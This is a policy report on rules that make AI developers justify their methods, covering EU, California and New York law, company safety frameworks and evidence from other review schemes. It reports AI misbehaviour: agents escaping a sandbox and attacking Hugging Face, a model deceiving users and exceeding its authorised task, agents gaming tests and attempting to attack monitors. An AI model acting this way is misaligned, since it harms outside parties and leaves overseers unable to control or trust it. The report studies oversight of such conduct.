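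The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

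By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. According to a report relayed in Uuk's newsletter, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question is close to one about method, because a developer's training choices affect how well people can follow what a model is doing.

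The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, the number in Stan's title. The European Central Bank used about three times as many to review banks' risk models, which are a much more settled technique. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about test results and computing power.

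A regulator that can demand any document still has to know which one to ask for. The FAA had extensive powers over Boeing but did not know enough about MCAS to use them. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn what to ask for.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

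These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and security, but the company decides what to promise on each.

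When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries could reveal a problem before a model is released. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

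The company therefore has to show that it follows its own procedures and disclose its conclusions about risk. It does not have to convince anyone that the risk is acceptable or explain why it chose a training method. If it makes a material change to its framework, however, the law requires it to publish its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be wrong. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The disclosures should also help legislators write better laws later.

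A weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. A prosecutor will struggle to prove that a company breached a commitment to "appropriate" testing, but can easily prove a breach of a commitment to read 200 of an agent's records every week, so lawyers may advise against writing the more specific one. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and think the state needs to strengthen independent evaluation.

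California's penalties are small for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.01% of that revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $300 million, or 3%.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made developers justify the risk itself against a legal standard. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, requiring developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

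New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A specialist office may ask better questions than a general prosecutor, particularly if it learns from the department's experience supervising banks. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

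No federal law imposes comparable duties. One pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most of these duties take effect when a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that arguments about AI may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour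 emerges as models improve.

According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it confines the model during training, and how it monitors the model.

The part on training addresses the coding team's problem. Staff should review the data, adjust the systems that score the model's work, and use AI agents to find and repair training environments that reward cheating. They should also check whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. To test confinement, attackers employed by the company repeatedly look for ways out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. If nobody responds to a high-priority monitoring alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

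#### Dissent and veto

Once the safety case is ready, another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. This partly answers Nancy Leveson's objection about confirmation bias, because one person has the job of finding evidence against the safety case.

The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can read the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, the company should have a plan for pausing every affected run.

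These reviewers have the competence and influence required by the Federal Reserve's old test for effective challenge, but their incentives are more doubtful. The head of research presumably wants the run to succeed, and the person who writes the dissent report has to keep working with the team afterwards. Still, a single veto can stop a run, so one independent-minded reviewer could make a difference.

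Timing could also be a problem. OpenAI's wording refers to continuing a run, while 卜 describes the duty as also covering the start. A team that starts its safety case halfway through a run will already be committed to its reward.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. No law requires OpenAI to follow them, but that could change if it wrote them into its framework under California's law, because it must comply with that framework.

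#### Reviews after training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The emphasis shifts from confining the model during research, to testing and monitoring it while staff use it, to preventing misuse after release. A coding agent that games its tests might do little damage in a sandbox but much more once staff let it change the company's software, so a second review makes sense even if the training has not changed.

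These rules add to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version links safeguards to a model's capabilities. At the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before release. At the "Critical" level, it must do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called the original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

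### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe the risk its models pose and the evidence for and against. The reports do not have to conclude that a model is safe. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, calls for a report every three to six months and for outside review in some circumstances. The reports should explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to one another.

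People writing a risk report can be more honest than people writing a safety case, because they can admit that they don't know whether a danger is under control. The British hospital teams wrote candidly for a similar reason. But a risk report can reach any conclusion, so it does not by itself stop anything, and someone still has to decide how much risk is too much.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases more directly. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant "critical capability level", the point at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. When a model reaches a warning threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the company's response.

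At both companies, the argument is mainly about what a model could do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and training methods serve as evidence. A team might argue that its agent is unlikely to pursue harmful goals because of how it was trained, and reviewers could then question the training method. If the team argued instead that the agent was too weak to do serious harm, reviewers might never ask about the reward used to train it.

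Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. The policies differ in what counts as evidence and in which risks they cover. xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while NVIDIA's and Cohere's emphasise risks in particular fields rather than catastrophic risks alone.

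Some outsiders are also gaining access to the companies. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Embedded evaluators could notice a badly designed reward long before a regulator received a model report, but access alone would not let them stop the training run.

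### Proposals to put the burden of proof on developers

Several proposals would make developers show that a model is safe enough before they proceed. Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing scheme would require this for high-risk systems before they are sold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends more cautiously that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

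Companies have started to ask for legislation too. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei runs Anthropic, which already does some of these things, so such a law would cost it less than a rival that does none of them. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but legislators should hear from others about the details.

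#### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind.

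As a common measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of n words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor scores 1. In practice, models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.

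Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but reinforcement learning can make a coding agent much better at finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two agents with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different risks, and a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more capable. Comparisons would also require companies to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

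Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore leaves most of Mashaw's six questions unanswered, including which forum developers would answer to. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Training methods could therefore matter, because some make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour, and a company that used them would have to explain how it could still monitor the model.

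The argument for shifting the burden of proof to developers is that they know the most about their models and profit from releasing them. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, present rules usually let the developer proceed, while these proposals would make it wait. The main difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. Without an agreed standard, a regulator might accept a weak argument or delay a harmless model for months. Some applications to England's Building Safety Regulator have been delayed that long.

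### Where the coding team would have to defend its reward

Suppose first that the coding team works for a large frontier developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States and has adopted OpenAI's guidelines. The team would have the following duties.

| Rule | What the team or company must justify | To whom | When | Can they stop the training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Choice of reward and the assumptions behind it | AI Office or national authority, on request | Usually after release | No, but the Commission can later restrict the model |
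| EU code of practice | Why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable | AI Office | Normally by release | No, but the Commission can later restrict the model |
| California's law | Changes to its safety framework; otherwise it discloses risks and follows the framework | Public, Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | At release, and regularly for internal use | No |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Public, new supervisory office, attorney general | Much the same | No |
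| OpenAI's guidelines | Training environments, confinement and monitoring | Senior leaders, after a colleague's dissent report | Before the run continues | Yes, any one of them |

Only Annex XI and OpenAI's guidelines would require the team to justify the reward itself. Under Annex XI, the team might write a paragraph that no official ever asks to see. Under the guidelines, it would have to show that it had looked for environments where the agent could cheat, and a colleague would try to prove that it had missed some. The guidelines' test is much harder, but the company could abandon it at any time.

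The other rules could still apply to the reward indirectly. If the agent's cheating led to a serious incident, the company would have to report the incident, and European officials could ask how the company had trained the agent. If the company had promised in its California framework to check its environments, the state's attorney general could ask whether it had done so.

Now suppose the team works for a small company that adapts an existing model with modest computing power. It could train its agent against the same tests, and the agent could learn the same tricks, but probably none of these rules would apply. The company might not have to justify the reward to anyone until a customer's billing program failed and the customer's lawyer demanded reasons.

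## Have justification duties changed AI practice so far?

Justification duties have led some AI researchers to notice risks they had missed, and a few to redesign their projects. At companies, the effect on documents is clearer than the effect on decisions. OpenAI delayed training runs and cancelled a release in 2026, but a serious incident and poor test results came first, so its safety rules may be only part of the reason.

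Nobody seems to have compared similar AI developers with and without a justification duty, as Bennear did for factories. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, news reports and counts of published documents.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

One small study with a comparison group tested the effect of reading a justification, not writing one. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while solving a problem using a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, which explains how and why the data was collected. Those 11 raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

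The datasheet seems to have changed what the engineers in Boyd's study thought about. A colleague who read the coding team's notes on its training environments might likewise ask whether the official fixes were still in the version history. But Boyd's engineers had no launch deadline, and they were talking to a researcher, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also can't show whether writing a datasheet helps its writer.

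When documentation is optional, developers tend to leave out information that could invite criticism. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, which are short descriptions of AI models, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and much less often completed the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a reviewer would need in order to question the training.

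### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has required some of its AI researchers to justify their work. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, under which a Stanford institute withheld grants until applicants had completed a review of the risks their research posed to society. American universities' existing ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in studies, and many decline to consider wider harms.

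Applicants wrote a statement of about a page describing the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explaining which design decisions would reduce those risks. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal. The panel could pass it with comments, ask the researchers to respond, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute made the final decision.

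In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began requiring them to say what they would do about it.

The panel sometimes questioned the training method itself. When one team wanted to build AI tutors for schools, panel members pointed out that a system rewarded for student engagement might focus on the students who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out. The coding team's reward has a similar flaw.

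The tutoring team answered some of the panel's other questions with specific commitments, such as designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. It responded to the objection about the reward by saying that solving the problem was one of the aims of the research, and by promising to work with experts on educational equity. The panel accepted this. Its objection came early enough to affect the design, but the team promised to look into the problem instead of changing the reward.

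#### What the researchers changed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Any effect on decisions therefore came from researchers changing their projects.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those whom the review panel had asked for a response, 67% said so. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not answer, the overall share would be about 38%.

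"Influenced" could mean almost anything, so the interviews are more informative. Bernstein and colleagues report what 16 researchers said about their designs.

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Could not name one yet, but expected some influence | 6 |
| Saw no change | 5 |
| Might have made a change, but had already collected the data | 1 |

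Two of the four who named a change described a significant one. An engineering researcher said that, after a strong reaction from the panel, the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. The other two had changed how they worked with local experts or handled privacy and possible misuse. The researcher who had already collected the data is a small example of why timing matters.

Changes in thinking were more common than changes in design. Eight of the 16 said the process had raised issues that were new to them, and six others had thought further about issues they already knew. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, including many that passed without a further response, panel members identified risks the researchers had not mentioned.

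One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Lerner and Tetlock would expect this, since the team knew in advance that it would face an audience whose views it probably could not predict.

These results probably make the review look better than it is. Its designers also evaluated it, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews. They had no record of what researchers thought or did beforehand, and a few applicants said they had chosen this grant programme because of the review. Every survey respondent was willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

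The evaluation also came too early to show whether researchers kept their promises, which Stanford planned to check through annual grant reports. Some promises were mainly about what researchers would write. For example, a team developing sensors to detect stress at work agreed to explain in its papers how the design protected privacy and why that mattered.

Requiring a statement as a condition of funding may achieve little if applicants choose to write about easy risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 statements for seed grants likewise discussed matters that the existing ethics board should have covered, such as consent from participants,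 but the review panel could at least return these statements with harder questions.

### Statements and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected and analysed these statements. By then the conference had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

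The statement was unlikely to have a large effect on research methods because authors generally wrote it after finishing the research, when the paper was the easiest thing to change. Bernstein and colleagues make this criticism of conference requirements in general, and designed their own review to take place before research began.

There is better evidence for a separate checklist on reproducibility, which NeurIPS introduced in 2019 along with a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Pineau and colleagues (2021) report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. This is a change in what researchers do, and it lets other people check their work. But nobody can say how much the checklist contributed, because the code policy began at the same time and more researchers were sharing code anyway.

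In 2024 NeurIPS tried using a language model to check authors' checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers, and that about 70% of survey respondents said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. This is encouraging, although authors who volunteer for extra checking are probably more willing than most to make changes.

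In the same experiment, authors could improve their results by inventing justifications, which the model sometimes accepted. Newer models may be harder to fool, but no reviewer, human or machine, can tell from a justification alone whether it matches the work. An AI company that used a model to approve its teams' justifications would also need to give that model access to the training records.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

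New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The audits cover the tools' results, and nobody has to defend how a developer built them. The law is therefore better evidence of whether companies comply with a public reporting duty than of what happens when developers must justify their methods.

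An auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. Oduro and colleagues explain that American discrimination law generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as suspect, but that this cut-off has little empirical basis. The city's law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that scores below 0.8.

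In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

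Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. Some employers may have abandoned a biased tool before publishing an audit of it. The law's supporters wanted decisions to change in this way, but a count of published audits would miss such cases.

New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, perhaps because applicants who never receive a notice do not know they have grounds to complain.

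Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had a similar duty to assess automated systems that make or support decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review. But when the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues published a register of about 300 automated tools in 2024, the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools probably did not need one, because they were too old or did not help make decisions about people. As in New York, the number of published assessments therefore does not show how many required ones are missing.

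### What frontier developers disclose and promise

Large AI developers have published more safety policies since 2023 but have not become steadily more open about their methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about building and using their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

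The fall probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the index added harder questions and several new companies. It is also weak evidence about whether the new laws work, because California's law had not yet taken effect and the EU's documentation duty for general-purpose models was only a few months old. The EU documentation goes to regulators on request, so a company could comply fully without raising its score.

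Requiring companies to publish safety policies can get the policies written, but it doesn't ensure that they contain much, and most contain little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the median company 20% for risk governance and between 16% and 21% for the other three parts of risk management. It also finds that some companies weakened earlier commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

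Whether companies keep their promises is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the American government in 2023. The average score was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

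#### When a promise becomes expensive

A safety promise affects a company's decisions most when keeping it would delay a product. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several such cases for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks companies' safety policies. The group chose the cases to argue for stricter rules, so they do not show how often companies break their promises.

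In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts by itself, as coding agents do. The numerical limit did not prevent the release because xAI also decided which models the rule covered.

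Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, but the company later said it had done extra checks. Google may have checked the model properly, but outsiders learned of the extra checks only by asking after the release.

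In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that the company could not provide. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but the German banks had a similar incentive and underestimated their risks.

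Now that Anthropic has removed its promise to pause, its staff may be more honest about what its models can do, because an alarming assessment has less serious consequences for the company. But such an assessment is also less likely to halt any work. Liberati and colleagues found much the same trade-off in British hospitals.

California's law may have encouraged companies to put their firmest promises in documents it can't enforce. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect, and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. A prosecutor could enforce only the thinner document. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as wanting to revise the voluntary policy quickly as the science changes.

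### Two complaints against OpenAI

The first dispute under California's law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

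OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

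Having to justify the release does not seem to have changed OpenAI's decision. The safety report explained why OpenAI thought it could release the model, and there is no sign that writing it led anyone to reconsider. But because OpenAI had published both the report and its framework, outsiders could compare them and argue that they did not match.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which included risk tiers for dangers such as loss of control. In September, the Midas Project made a broader complaint. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for its three major releases since May, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra.

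OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That gap matters because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

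OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, nobody outside the company could examine its reasons, and the new framework had not yet led to the public record that the Midas Project expected. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the missing assessments delayed a release.

### The delay to Astra's training

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, which is the best evidence so far that a developer's safety rules can affect a training method before the model is finished. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including part of Astra's, although Astra had not been involved.

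The company held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for the environments they ran in. It restarted the main run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments a few days later. It also concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development.

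OpenAI then published evidence for going ahead. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI had also changed Astra's training, partly by grading its behaviour more carefully and consistently during reinforcement learning. This is close to justifying a method, since the company described a change in training and offered a test result to show that it had worked. But OpenAI designed the test and decided whether the result was good enough.

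The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* presents the slowdown as a case where the framework affected a real decision, and notes that OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology. That reading is plausible for the safeguards, which the framework required. But any company whose agents had just attacked another business would have had strong reasons to stop and investigate, so the attack probably caused the two-week pause. The framework may have affected what OpenAI had to show before it resumed.

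### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

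In this case, OpenAI gave up a planned product after the model fell short of the company's release standard in safety tests. The decision clearly changed, but it is less clear that a duty to justify changed it, because the release standard resembles a performance standard more than a justification requirement.

A review process still had to exist for the tests to matter. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. It published its guidelines on safety cases for training on the same day that it confirmed the cancellation. The guidelines may describe what staff were already doing, but publishing them cannot have caused the cancellation, because the company had already decided on it.

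OpenAI also had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The tests probably informed the decision, and the review process gave safety staff a chance to press for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have released the model without a written standard.

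### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned from the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

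Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and reports his view that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

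His account matters because he saw unusually well how the company wrote its justifications. If the work on 12 reports had made launches as careful as he thought necessary, he would presumably have said so. The reports may still have led to smaller improvements, and one former employee's judgement is not enough to establish what happened inside a large company, but his account fits the pattern of decoupling.

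The reports are also a biased sample of OpenAI's decisions, because the company publishes one only when it launches a model. The 12 reports contain nothing about models it cancelled, and none covers GPT-6.1 Astra. The duty to write launch reports did not cause Robinson's resignation, though writing them gave him much of the knowledge behind his criticism.

### California's lawsuit

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The case relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a company's written assurances can be used against it even if no AI law required them.

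The California Attorney General alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

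If the attorney general's allegations are true, OpenAI's written policies did not prevent the attack, but they gave the state a standard for judging the company afterwards. The suit could make other developers follow their policies more closely, or promise less. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over detailed records of the incidents. Those records could show whether anyone questioned the test environment before the attack, and how managers responded.

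## How far do lessons from other engineering fields carry over to AI?

Lessons about organising a review carry over fairly well, including who should question a method, how early, and with what power to stop it. Other fields' lessons about proving safety are harder to apply, because engineers understand an aircraft far better than anyone understands a large AI model, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

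| Field | Who justifies | To whom | When | Standard | Who can refuse | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil (Britain) | Operator | Safety regulator | Before operating, and after major changes | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Regulator | Some objections led to new equipment; effect on accidents unproven |
| Aviation (US) | Manufacturer | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | During design and testing | Detailed rules and limits on failure rates | FAA | Very few crashes, but no comparison group; review missed the 737 MAX's flaw |
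| Banking (Germany) | Bank | Supervisor | Before a model affects capital, then yearly | Sound method, and estimates that match defaults | Supervisor | Good comparison, which found that approved models understated risk |
| Licensed engineering (US) | Named engineer | Building official; state board after a failure | Before construction | Building code and competent practice | Building official | Individual cases only |
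| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Developer | AI Office | Mostly by release or on request | Remaining systemic risk is acceptable | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can restrict a model later | Too new to judge |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Project team | Senior leaders | Before release, sometimes during training | The company's own thresholds | Senior leaders | A few delays and one cancelled release, with several possible causes |

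In the first four fields, someone outside the project can refuse to approve a product before it goes into use. With AI, EU officials can act only after that point. AI companies have people who can refuse approval, but those people work for the company.

The evidence that these industries' practices work is weak in nearly every field, so anyone who wants AI developers to copy them is relying mostly on expert opinion.

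### The case for AI safety cases

The 2024 papers *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, and *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, did much to bring safety cases into AI. Both point out that industries such as nuclear power already use them.

Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make. The coding team could argue that its agent is too weak to cause a disaster, that its controls would stop the agent even if it tried, or that the agent could do serious harm but can be trusted not to. The fourth argument relies on an assessment of the agent by another AI system that the team has good reason to trust. As agents become more capable, the first argument stops working and developers have to rely on the others, which are harder to support.

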